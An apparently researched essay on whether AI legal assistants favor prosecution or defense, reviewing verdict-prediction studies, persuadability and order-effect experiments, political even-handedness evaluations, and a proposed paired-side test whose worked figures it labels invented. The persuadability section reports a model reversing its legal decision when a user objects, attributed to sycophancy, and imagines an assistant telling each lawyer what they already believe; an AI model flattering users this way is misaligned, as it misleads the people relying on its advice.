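A model's verdict can be checked against a court's ruling, but the Swiss summaries had no correct score because no one knows how many helpful facts a fair summary should keep. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee gave small open models the facts of 3,412 real Korean criminal cases and compared the models' verdicts with the courts'. Two of the three models found more than 80% of the acquitted defendants guilty. Adding a second copy of the model to argue for the defense sharply reduced these errors but also made those two models acquit many more defendants whom the courts had convicted.

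### Why the written facts favor conviction

The cases include 1,291 convictions and 2,121 acquittals. Jeong and Lee found the acquittals by searching trial court judgments for phrases such as "lack of proof of crime" and "self-defense". Few real courts acquit this often, but testing for wrongful guilty verdicts requires many innocent defendants.

The models read the part of each judgment that describes the alleged crime. Like the police reports in the charging study, this part gives the accusing side's version of events, even when the court acquits.

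Earlier systems could not reject that version. According to *Beyond Guilt* (2024), legal models assigned a charge to every case because no suitable dataset included innocent verdicts. *Beyond Guilt* used a language model to rewrite existing cases so that the defendant was innocent, then checked the results by hand and trained on them.

Jeong and Lee trained a model this way and tested it on the Korean cases. Its false guilty rate, the share of acquitted defendants it found guilty, was 82.93%. They argue that it had learned to spot artificial clues. In one rewritten case, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to keep her from jumping off a building. In a real acquittal, by contrast, a passenger punches a driver, the two grapple and fall, and the passenger dies of a head injury. The reader has to infer self-defense from the order of events.

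### A defense lawyer at each stage

Korean criminal law, like German law, divides guilt into three questions:

- **Offense:** does the conduct meet the definition of a crime?
- **Unlawfulness:** did the defendant have a justification, such as self-defense?
- **Culpability:** can the law hold this person responsible, or does something such as insanity prevent it?

Jeong and Lee's system goes through these questions in order. It first extracts who acted, against whom, what they did and with what state of mind. One copy of the model then acts as judge and gives a preliminary answer. A second copy acts as defense lawyer and either challenges that answer with quotations from the facts or states that it has no objection. The judge copy, instructed to accept only defense points that fit the facts, then decides again. If any stage favors the defendant, the system acquits and stops.

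In one case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money in a card game came back with a knife, threatened to kill the defendant and wounded him slightly. After someone took the knife away, the defendant pinned the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes and called the police twice. The man later died. The judge copy first decided that the danger had ended when the knife was gone. The lawyer copy pointed out that the man was still struggling and making threats, and that the length of the restraint had depended on when the police arrived. The judge copy then accepted self-defense, although all these facts were in the original text and the lawyer copy had only made them more salient.

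With the defense lawyer, the false guilty rate on the Korean cases was 16.69%, compared with 82.93% for the earlier trained system. But the trained system is a poor baseline because it also acquitted 50.12% of the defendants whom courts had convicted. It found a larger share of innocent defendants guilty than of guilty ones, so reversing all its verdicts would have made it more accurate.

A better comparison is the same model, Qwen-2.5-7B, run through the same three stages without a lawyer. The false guilty rate was then 84.49%, so the lawyer still made a large difference. The improvement was similar whether the court had acquitted because proof was lacking, because the act was justified, or because the defendant was not responsible. But the false acquittal rate, the share of convicted defendants whom the model acquitted, rose from 9.99% to 31.29%.

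### Separating leaning from skill

A model can lower its false guilty rate simply by acquitting more people. In an extreme example, Jeong and Lee added the defense lawyer to the earlier trained system and tested it on Chinese cases. The false guilty rate fell to 0.40%, but the system acquitted 99.60% of the guilty defendants.

Another of their tests shows a less extreme trade-off. It used Qwen-2.5-7B on Chinese cases, and a model had written the innocent ones. Adding the lawyer cut the false guilty rate from 53.21% to 10.71% and raised the false acquittal rate from 3.93% to 33.93%.

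Signal detection theory can separate a model's skill at judging guilt from its leaning toward one verdict. It treats the model as if it gave each case a score for apparent guilt and returned a guilty verdict whenever the score passed a threshold. Guilty defendants score higher on average than innocent ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. Skill, called d-prime, is the distance between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A d-prime of zero means the model can't tell the groups apart. The threshold is measured from the midpoint between the averages, so the model leans toward guilty verdicts when the threshold is negative and toward acquittal when it is positive.

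Both quantities can be calculated from the two error rates. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1:

**d-prime = z(guilty defendants found guilty) − z(innocent defendants found guilty)**

**threshold = −½ × [z(guilty defendants found guilty) + z(innocent defendants found guilty)]**

The model distinguished guilty from innocent defendants about equally well with and without the lawyer, but with the lawyer its leaning moved from guilt to acquittal. Without the lawyer, it found 96.07% of guilty defendants and 53.21% of innocent ones guilty (z = 1.759 and 0.081), so its d-prime was 1.68 and its threshold was −0.92. With the lawyer, those shares were 66.07% and 10.71% (z = 0.414 and −1.242), so its d-prime was 1.66 and its threshold was +0.41.

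These figures were calculated from the paper's published error rates and do not appear in the paper itself. The calculation assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 280 guilty and 280 innocent cases, which gives the change in d-prime a margin of error of about ±0.4. Skill may have risen or fallen modestly, but the shift in threshold is far too large to be due to chance.

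The same calculation for the Korean cases gives a more varied picture:

| Model on the Korean cases | False guilty | False acquittals | d-prime | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trained system | 82.9% | 50.1% | −0.95 | −0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.5% | 10.0% | 0.27 | −1.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with lawyer | 16.7% | 31.3% | 1.45 | +0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.2% | 1.2% | 0.98 | −1.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B with lawyer | 29.9% | 36.1% | 0.88 | +0.09 |
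| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 45.1% | 0.46 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with lawyer | 46.4% | 19.1% | 0.97 | −0.39 |

The lawyer again changed Gemma's leaning but not its ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Qwen became much better at telling them apart. Llama also improved, but it started near neutral and ended up leaning toward guilt, so it convicted more innocent people with a defense lawyer than without one. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper". That description fits Gemma and the Chinese test, but not Qwen or Llama on the Korean cases.

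Some of the gains in skill on the Korean cases may come from differences in how judges word the facts of convictions and acquittals. Most of the acquittals were for insufficient evidence. A court judges the strength of the evidence from witnesses and documents, which a model can't weigh when it reads only a description of the alleged crime.

### Where the threshold should be

The presumption of innocence calls for a threshold that favors acquittal, not a neutral one. Jeong and Lee begin with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and half the defendants are guilty, the best threshold for a model with a d-prime of 1.66 is about +1.4. By that standard, the lawyer moved the model's threshold in the right direction but not far enough.

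They also argue that a wrongful conviction is irreversible, while a wrongful acquittal can be corrected. This argument is more persuasive in Korea, where prosecutors can appeal an acquittal, than in the United States, where an acquittal is generally final.

The wording of the prompt largely determines the threshold for a guilty verdict. A softer version of the lawyer left Qwen with a false guilty rate of 58.84% on the Korean cases. On a second set of Chinese cases, replacing the lawyer with a critic that had no duty to the defense raised the rate from 23.20% to 56.40%, so telling an agent to check the reasoning was less effective than telling it to argue for the defense. But Jeong and Lee didn't test a matching agent for the prosecution, so we don't know how the model would decide with an advocate on each side.

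Many of the extra acquittals appear to be slips. Of Qwen's 404 false acquittals, 370 came at the offense stage. In roughly 68% of those, the model's verdict was that the conduct did not meet the definition of the crime, even though its reasoning concluded that it did. A lawyer who read only the verdict would miss the contradiction.

Commercial models benefited less. On the Korean cases, the defense lawyer reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's false guilty rate from 76.75% to 61.95%, but GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 59.71% to 58.46%. Without published false acquittal rates, readers can't separate the models' skill from their leaning toward one side. All of these models are well behind current ones. The quality of the defense arguments is also uncertain, because the reviewers who gave them an average of 4.42 out of 5 in 50 cases were police investigators, not defense lawyers.

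### Stronger advocates before model judges

If an advocate can change a model's verdict, the advocate's ability should matter too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes the experiment with AI advocates and AI judges that Legal Futures reported. Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose split decisions because competent judges had reached different answers.

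Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case, 1,200 in total. Twenty judges decided between pairs of arguments from different advocates. Most of the judges were the same models run at two reasoning settings. Because advocates were randomly assigned to sides, each would have won about half the time if the judge's decisions did not depend on argument quality.

Legal Futures reported that stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge, averaged over all pairings. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. If an assistant drafted better arguments for prosecutors than for defenders, that difference could therefore change the outcomes under a model judge. The study did not look for such a difference.

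Suttle and Lillis also matched each advocate against itself, giving one version a summary of the arguments from the real case and the other only the facts and the legal question. The version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%, though only one of the eight differences was statistically significant on its own. An advocate without the real lawyers' arguments therefore seems less likely to win, though usually only slightly.

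A model that advocates rarely sway isn't necessarily a good judge. GPT-5-nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, was the least affected by the quality of the advocate. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two parties, it changed its decision in 58% of cases, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5-nano probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

Another test involved only one advocate, which is closer to how a lawyer uses an assistant. Each model first decided a case without arguments and then received an argument for the opposite side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, changed its decision in 11% of cases when the argument came in a new conversation and in 55% when the same argument came as the user's reply to its first decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its decision less often when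 its earlier decision was in the conversation.

Suppose an assistant advises a prosecutor to drop the oxycodone case because of the twelve extra minutes. If the prosecutor objects, a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 might reverse its advice even though the law and the facts haven't changed. It might do the same for a defense lawyer who objects to advice to plead guilty, which would reinforce whatever each lawyer already believed.

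The study did not compare its model judges with human judges, and its cases were disputed appeals, not trials on guilt. Two law graduates did compare 180 pairs of arguments, but they agreed on only 100. Like the model judges, both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate. The model judges ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so model judges may respond to features that lawyers don't value.

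### The order of the evidence

Verdicts can also change when only the order of the evidence changes. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each had an introduction, a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence. The researchers varied which passage came last and asked the model to rate the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the conditions, the model also rated it after the first passage. Each model completed 720 trials with each prompt.

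An earlier study had put the same cases to Polish judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people without legal training. The table shows the average final ratings:

| Who rated guilt | Innocence passage last | Guilt passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
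| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the human participants all gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating passage came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. Asking GPT-4o for an early rating also raised its final rating in both orders, so an office that asks for a first impression after the police report could get a harsher full assessment later than if it had asked only once.

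Bessis and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be prepared to justify the rating. None of these prompts removed the order effect from either model. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its effect by about 0.3 points, and telling GPT-5.2 to be prepared to justify the rating increased its effect by about 0.4.

An order effect becomes a bias toward one side only when the files consistently put that side last. If an office's software always places the police report after the defendant's statement, a model like GPT-4o would tend to overrate guilt. If the order were reversed, it would tend to underrate guilt. The effect is harder to predict in real case files, which rarely separate into two passages. The experiment also used only six cases, and moving a passage changed both its place in the sequence and its distance from the final question.

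The party presented last doesn't always have the advantage. In tests by Suttle and Lillis, eight of the 20 judges consistently favored one position, but three of those eight favored the party presented first. An office would have to test its own model on its own documents before choosing an order.

Other irrelevant details can also affect a model. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed personal and procedural details in Chinese judgments, such as the defendant's ethnicity or whether the court broadcast the trial. All 16 models showed unfairness, and newer models were not significantly fairer. But the main test of bias used the length of prison sentences, so it provides little evidence about verdicts.

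### A defendant speaks to simulated jurors

The defense lawyer in the Korean study argued points of law. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested whether a personal statement from the defendant would also help. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed US criminal cases, each with two versions of the defendant, and a statement of about 15 sentences for each version. A practicing lawyer reviewed the cases. Each of 20 models then played 12 jurors, with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and chose a verdict with and without the statement. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000.

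A legal expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0, for not guilty, to 15. The statement left severity unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average after the statement. The average changes were small, from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. Claude Opus 4.6 became more lenient in about 8% of decisions and harsher in about 14%.

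The statements often contained admissions, so these results may not reflect a bias against the defense. In one case, a woman's partner dies of a single stab wound during a fight in her apartment, with no witnesses. In her statement, she describes his threats and says he came at her with a bottle, which supports self-defense. She also says she "reacted", which makes it harder to argue that she didn't stab him. Many defense lawyers would have advised her not to testify, and a juror who becomes harsher after hearing her statement may be responding to new evidence.

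People reacted similarly. Wu had 12 Americans without legal training judge 25 of the cases before and after the statement. They kept the same severity in 70% of decisions, became harsher in 17% and became more lenient in 13%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the statements themselves explain part of the effect. The study had no matching statement from a prosecutor or victim, so it can't show whether the models gave less weight to one side's words.

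The juror's profile mattered more consistently. Jurors with conservative profiles were harsher than those with liberal profiles, and most models were more lenient after a statement when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. The models may be reproducing stereotypes about jurors, because GPT-5.4 wrote the profiles and rated their politics. Unlike a real jury, the simulated jurors also never deliberated together.

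A defense lawyer who uses such a simulation to prepare for trial should be careful, because the choice of model could determine whether the lawyer advises the client to speak. Grok-4.3 became more lenient on average after a statement, while Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher.

### From verdicts to drafts and searches

A model's leaning in verdicts is most relevant when an assistant recommends an outcome, as in a charging memo. Many other tasks, such as drafting a motion or finding cases, don't require the model to choose an outcome. The charging study couldn't separate a leaning toward prosecution from poor legal skill. Separating the two would require cases with a known correct outcome and the model's error rate in each direction.

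The Korean study also gives direct evidence that a model's verdicts don't predict its drafting, since a model that leaned strongly toward guilt still wrote a useful defense. Copies of Qwen served as both judge and defense lawyer. Qwen found 84% of the acquitted defendants guilty when it judged alone, and the arguments it wrote for the defense reduced that figure to 17%.

Conversely, a model with balanced verdicts could draft less forcefully for one side or rank that side's best cases too low. Verdict tests would miss both problems because they supply the facts and usually the arguments, and score only the model's final choice.

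They can also leave out the most important legal issue. In the oxycodone case, that issue is how the police obtained the pills. Neither the three-stage system's questions nor the instructions for the defense lawyer mention it, so even a skilled and well-balanced model could find the driver guilty without considering the twelve extra minutes.

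## How to test an assistant that serves both sides

None of the experiments so far compares equally strong arguments for both sides in a research product that lawyers use. Pulvino and colleagues had the model forecast charges for the defense, not argue against them, and the Greek study had no prosecutor. Cho and colleagues covered both sides but didn't match the facts for strength or give the models a database to search. The librarians and companies that compared real products mostly scored accuracy. Most parts of such a test could come from these studies. Nobody appears to have run one, so the figures in the worked examples are invented.

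### Case files and matched arguments

The test needs case files in which both sides have something to argue, for example 60 drug and weapons cases. Closed cases are realistic, but if a court published an opinion, the assistant may find it in a search and copy its reasoning. To avoid this, testers can choose cases that ended without a published opinion, or change the names, dates and incidental facts.

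Two defense lawyers and two prosecutors then read each file separately and list every argument that a competent lawyer could make for either side. Their lists should include arguments from silence, such as that the police report gives no reason for keeping the driver. These arguments mostly help the defense, because the State has the burden of proof. They may be harder for a model to raise because the file has no sentence to quote.

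Next, the four experts rate how likely a judge would be to accept each argument and how much it would change the outcome. The experts' roles may influence their ratings. Cho and colleagues cite studies in which legal actors found evidence more credible when it suited their side. The average rating should therefore give defense lawyers and prosecutors equal weight. The testers then pair each defense argument with a prosecution argument of about the same strength and leave out the rest. In the worked example, each file has four such pairs.

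Matching arguments by strength can exclude the most important one. In the oxycodone case, the argument about the twelve extra minutes could end the prosecution, and the State may have nothing equally strong to pair with it. A matched test therefore shows only how an assistant treats comparable arguments, and decisive ones need a separate test. Requiring four pairs also favors closely contested cases, so the results may not hold for one-sided ones.

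### Prompts that differ only in the side

In a paired-side test, the assistant gets the same case file twice, once for each side. The prompts should be identical except for the name of the party. For example, both could name the lawyer's client and request that side's arguments in order of importance, with an explanation of each. The Swiss prompts for criminal cases did not meet this standard, because only the defense attorney's prompt requested arguments that would help a client. To study the prosecutor's duty to consider evidence that helps the accused, testers can add that duty to the prompt in a separate run.

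A third prompt should state no role and call only for an assessment of the legal issues. It shows what a lawyer gets when they want advice instead of advocacy. Testers should run it first from a new account, then from accounts used for a week on either charging memos or defense motions, because a model may infer the user's side from earlier work.

Every prompt has to run several times. Hu and colleagues note that models can answer identical prompts differently even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness. An argument that appears in two of five runs counts as 0.4. Running each prompt more times doesn't make up for having too few files.

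Answer length also matters, because a longer answer has room for more points. In the Swiss summaries of criminal cases, OpenAI's o1 averaged 670 words for the defense and 425 for the prosecutor. Testers can run the prompts without a word limit, to measure all the help each side gets, and again with the same limit for both, to see what the assistant keeps when space is short.

### Grading the drafts

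A grader receives one draft and one argument from the list. They record whether the draft conveys the argument in any wording, where it ranks among the listed arguments, how many words it gets and how confidently the draft presents it. On a five-point confidence scale, "a court will probably exclude the pills" might get a 4 and "the defense may wish to explore the length of the stop" a 1.

Graders should not know which product or prompt produced a draft. Software can remove phrases such as "our client", which may have revealed the user's role to the Swiss annotators. But graders can still tell which side an argument helps, so removing such phrases hides only part of what could influence them.

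If the assistant runs each of three prompts five times on each of 60 files, it produces 900 drafts. Checking each draft for eight arguments takes 7,200 decisions, or 240 hours at two minutes per decision. Testers would usually have a language model grade most drafts and lawyers check a sample.

The simplest result is the side gap:

**Side gap = (defense arguments surfaced ÷ all defense arguments) − (prosecution arguments surfaced ÷ all prosecution arguments)**

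In a paired-side test, the first fraction comes from the defense lawyer's draft and the second from the prosecutor's. With the no-role prompt, both fractions come from a single draft.

The side gap ignores order. A rank-weighted version of it, for drafts that cover both sides, gives each argument a weight of 1 divided by its position, so the first argument gets 1, the second gets 1/2 and the third gets 1/3. An omitted argument gets zero. Each side's total is then divided by the highest total it could have reached, which for four arguments is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. Three invented memos show how the two measures differ:

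| Order of the arguments in the memo | Side gap | Rank-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four prosecution, then four defense | 0 | −70 points |
| Alternating, prosecution first | 0 | −30 points |
| One defense, then four prosecution | −75 points | −14 points |

The first memo includes everything but puts the whole defense case last, which only the rank-weighted gap detects. The second has a negative score merely because one side has to come first, so a single memo's score means little and testers should average over many files. The third leaves out three defense arguments, but its rank-weighted gap is small because the remaining defense argument comes first. Testers should therefore report both measures and choose the weights before seeing any results, because different weights could change the conclusion.

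### A result from 60 files

Suppose the assistant surfaces 156 of the 240 defense arguments for defense lawyers and 186 of the 240 prosecution arguments for prosecutors. The side gap is 65.0% − 77.5% = −12.5 points. For each file, defense lawyers get an average of 2.6 of their side's four arguments, and prosecutors get 3.1.

If every argument were an independent observation, the standard error of this gap would be:

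**√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 240 + 0.775 × 0.225 ÷ 240) = 0.041, or 4.1 points**

A confusing file may cause the assistant to miss several arguments at once. A correction called the design effect accounts for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of arguments per side in each file and ρ is the correlation between their results.

The Swiss study gives a rough idea of ρ, although it measured something different. When a model rated the bias of o1's summaries, differences between cases accounted for about 18% of the variation left after allowing for the user's role. With four arguments per side, a ρ of 0.18 gives a design effect of about 1.5. This raises the standard error to 5.0 points and widens the 95% confidence interval to about −22 to −3.

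The assistant in this example probably gives the defense less help, but the difference could be large or nearly negligible. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 230 files, so small tests can reliably detect only large gaps. In a real test, researchers could measure the gap in each file and compute the margin from the spread of those gaps, rather than assuming a design effect.

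### One decisive point in a long file

In a planted-argument test, testers hide one decisive point in a long file and check whether the assistant finds it. They don't need a list of matched arguments because they know in advance what the assistant should find.

For example, a 300-page version of the oxycodone file might contain a police report that doesn't mention the delay. On page 212, a transcript of the body-camera video shows the officer handing over the warning at 9:14 and asking to search the car at 9:26. A second version helps the prosecution instead. Its police report states the delay, but on page 212 a dispatcher tells the officer at 9:14 that the driver matches the description of someone who just robbed a pharmacy. That message could justify keeping the driver longer.

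Testers pair the defense lawyer's prompt with the first version and the prosecutor's with the second. They can also swap the prompts to see whether the assistant warns lawyers about the opponent's best point, which a prosecutor needs to know when deciding whether to charge.

Suppose testers build 100 such pairs of files. The assistant finds both points in 60 pairs, neither in 12, only the prosecution's in 20, and only the defense's in 8. In total, it finds 80 of the prosecution's points and 68 of the defense's. The 72 pairs with matching results don't show which side the assistant favors. If it favored neither side, there would be about a 4% chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 in the other 28 pairs.

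The two planted points, one helping each side, must be equally hard to find. A reader can see at once that a dispatcher's message matters, but will notice a delay only by comparing two times. Testers could give the files to lawyers with a time limit and keep only the pairs in which the lawyers find both points about equally often. Testers should also make the planted passages look ordinary and vary the page they appear on, because models may neglect the middle of a long text.

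The percentages matter as well as the difference between them. An assistant that found each side's decisive point 30% of the time would show no difference, but neither side could rely on it.

### Separating the search from the draft

A gap can come from the search, the drafting or both. If a product shows its search results, testers can check whether the search returned a supporting authority for each argument. The invented gap of −12.5 points might then break down as follows, assuming that the drafts never used an argument without support:

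| Stage | Defense | Prosecution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search found support | 180 of 240 (75.0%) | 192 of 240 (80.0%) | −5.0 points |
| Draft used a supported argument | 156 of 180 (86.7%) | 186 of 192 (96.9%) | −10.2 points |
| Both stages together | 156 of 240 (65.0%) | 186 of 240 (77.5%) | −12.5 points |

If the drafts had used supported defense arguments as often as supported prosecution arguments, the overall gap would have been about −5 points. The search therefore accounts for about five points and the drafting for the other seven or eight. To confirm this, testers can turn off the search and give the model a fixed packet with authorities for all eight arguments. Any remaining gap comes from the drafting.

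A vendor could fix the first problem by changing its search index or ranking, but would have to change the model or its instructions to fix the second.

### Isolating trained values

To see whether trained values affect the drafting, testers can keep the legal issue the same and change how sympathetic the crime is. In every version of the file, an officer stops a driver, writes a warning, and then questions the driver for twelve more minutes. A search turns up medicine the driver was delivering to an uninsured neighbor in one version, and photographs of children the driver had been following in another. What the officer found does not affect whether the stop had already gone on too long.

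If the assistant raises 75% of the defense arguments in the medicine case and 60% in the photographs case, but the same share of prosecution arguments in both, the type of crime has changed how much help the defense lawyer gets on an identical legal question.

The changed details must be legally irrelevant. When Hu and colleagues changed personal details in Chinese judgments, they excluded crimes for which a detail could legitimately affect the sentence, as the defendant's occupation could in a bribery case. In the traffic stop, the officer must not learn about the photographs before the search, because that knowledge could justify a longer stop.

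Even a clear result could have two explanations. The model may have learned caution in its later training, or its general training text may contain few examples of lawyers trying to exclude evidence of such crimes. Testers can investigate this by comparing versions of an open model from before and after the later training, if its developer has released both.

The earlier version continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so both versions should receive the same unfinished documents to complete. One could be a defense motion that sets out the facts and breaks off after "The court should exclude the evidence because". The other could be a matching brief for the State that breaks off after "The court should admit the evidence because". If the gap appears only in the later version, the later training is the likely cause.

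That training also teaches a model to follow instructions and write in a certain style, either of which could affect the result. The same problem limits what Peter and colleagues' comparison of climate answers can show. A stricter experiment would train two copies of a model on the same material, except for the examples meant to teach values. Only the developer can do this for a closed commercial model.

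### What the political tests measure

AI developers already run paired tests on politics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an evaluation with 1,350 pairs of prompts written from opposing ideological perspectives, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. A Claude model checks whether the two answers in each pair are comparable in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the tested model refused.

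Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories that argued a political position and requests to persuade the user of one. The persuasion requests are close to a lawyer's request for advocacy.

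Newer scores are slightly higher but come with less detail. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news outlet, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic's October 2026 post on the US midterms scored Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at 99% for even-handedness. The outlet found no stated number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that run. It then ran its own 36-pair test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, using a grader from outside Anthropic, which judged between 34 and 36 pairs even-handed. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

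OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different approach, which uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions with different political slants, from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five faults. One of them, "asymmetric coverage", means emphasizing one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.

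The worst-case scores on OpenAI's bias scale, which runs from 0 to 1 (lower is better), were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models, which are also old now, scored about 30% lower. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common faults. Charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias, and acknowledged that the rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues. But nearly every request from a litigator concerns a dispute between two sides, so a low rate of bias among consumers is weak evidence that the rate would be low in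 a law office.

An assistant can look much more one-sided when a test doesn't assign it a side. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen political questions for The Washington Post, limiting each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 57%.

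OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products. The word limit probably made the answers more one-sided, because such short answers have little room for a second view. Even if the models had been the same, these results would not contradict Anthropic's high scores, because a model can help both sides equally when each requests advocacy and still favor one when nobody states a side. A legal test therefore needs both the no-role prompt and the paired prompts.

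### What carries over to legal work

Mirrored prompts, a separate count of refusals, and runs with and without the product's standing instructions would also work for legal assistants. Comparing runs with and without the instructions is especially useful because a legal vendor writes its own. Anthropic instructs Claude to be even-handed in its consumer products, so scores obtained with those instructions may not apply to a legal product built on the same model.

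The scores themselves transfer poorly to legal work. Two answers can be scored as comparable in depth and quality even if one omits the argument that would win the case, because the evaluation doesn't check answers against a list of arguments. The even-handedness score also doesn't show which political side the failed pairs favored, so it would be the same whether they all favored one side or were evenly divided.

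OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because search relies on separate systems for finding and selecting sources. In legal research, much of the risk comes from those systems. OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage also exempts one-sided answers that users request, which are a large part of a lawyer's work.

Politics also differs from law in what counts as fair. Treating both sides similarly is a reasonable goal on a question such as whether to abolish capital punishment, but in a criminal case it is fair only when their arguments are equally strong.

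### Graders with a bias of their own

Both developers used their own models as graders, which may miss faults they share with the models they test. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded answers to 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. In a legal test, a grader like this might approve three polite paragraphs on how hard it is to exclude evidence, even if they never argued for excluding the pills.

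Asking whether a draft contains a specific argument makes this error less likely, but a grader may still recognize one side's arguments more readily. Suppose the assistant surfaces 77.5% of each side's arguments, with no gap between them. If the grader recognizes every prosecution argument in the drafts but misses 16% of the defense arguments, the measured rate for the defense will be 65.1%. The grader's misses alone would produce a gap of −12.4 points, almost the same as in the worked example.

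To detect this, lawyers should grade a random sample of drafts without seeing the model's grades. For each side, they can then calculate the grader's hit rate, which is the share of arguments present in the drafts that it found, and its false credit rate, which is the share of absent arguments that it marked as present. These rates allow a correction:

**True share = (reported share − false credit rate) ÷ (hit rate − false credit rate)**

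The formula gives 77.5% for a reported share of 65.1%, a hit rate of 84% and no false credits, which eliminates the gap. The sample must be large enough to estimate both rates for each side, and it should include lawyers from both sides. Uncertainty about these rates widens the margin of error.

A grader from another developer is a useful second check, but agreement between two models doesn't prove them right. Trienes and colleagues found that models from different families tend to keep similar information in summaries, so they may also miss similar arguments.

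### Why a fairness toolkit isn't enough

Existing software for testing legal fairness mostly addresses discrimination. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that people can use without programming skills. It builds on data from Hu and colleagues, who took 1,100 Chinese judicial documents and changed one detail at a time to produce 177,100 versions of the case facts. The details belong to 65 categories that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's gender.

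JustEva sends these facts to a model, which predicts a prison sentence, and calculates three results:

- **Inconsistency** is how often the prediction changes when an irrelevant detail changes.
- **Bias** is a systematic tendency for a detail to lengthen or shorten the predicted sentence.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** is a difference between groups in how far the predictions are from the real sentences.

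Xue and colleagues tested three models that are now old. Changing an irrelevant detail altered the prediction in 13% to 14% of cases. GLM 4 showed significant bias in 27 of the 65 categories, and Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5 each showed it in 30. At the study's 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three per model.

Like other tests for discrimination, JustEva can't show whether a model favors the prosecution or the defense. A model that predicted overly long sentences for every defendant would show no bias in any category.

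JustEva's statistical methods are still useful. Like the charging study, JustEva compares each document only with altered versions of itself. It also adjusts for the number of comparisons. Without that adjustment, a test that calculated separate side gaps for 20 legal issues would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one significant gap at the 5% level even if none existed, assuming the results were independent.

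Hu and colleagues found that, across 16 models, more accurate models tended to show more bias, so a high accuracy score is not evidence that a product treats both sides alike. They also found that less consistent models tended to show less bias, possibly because random variation hid systematic differences. An erratic legal assistant could pass a small test for the same reason.

### Is there a neutral list of arguments?

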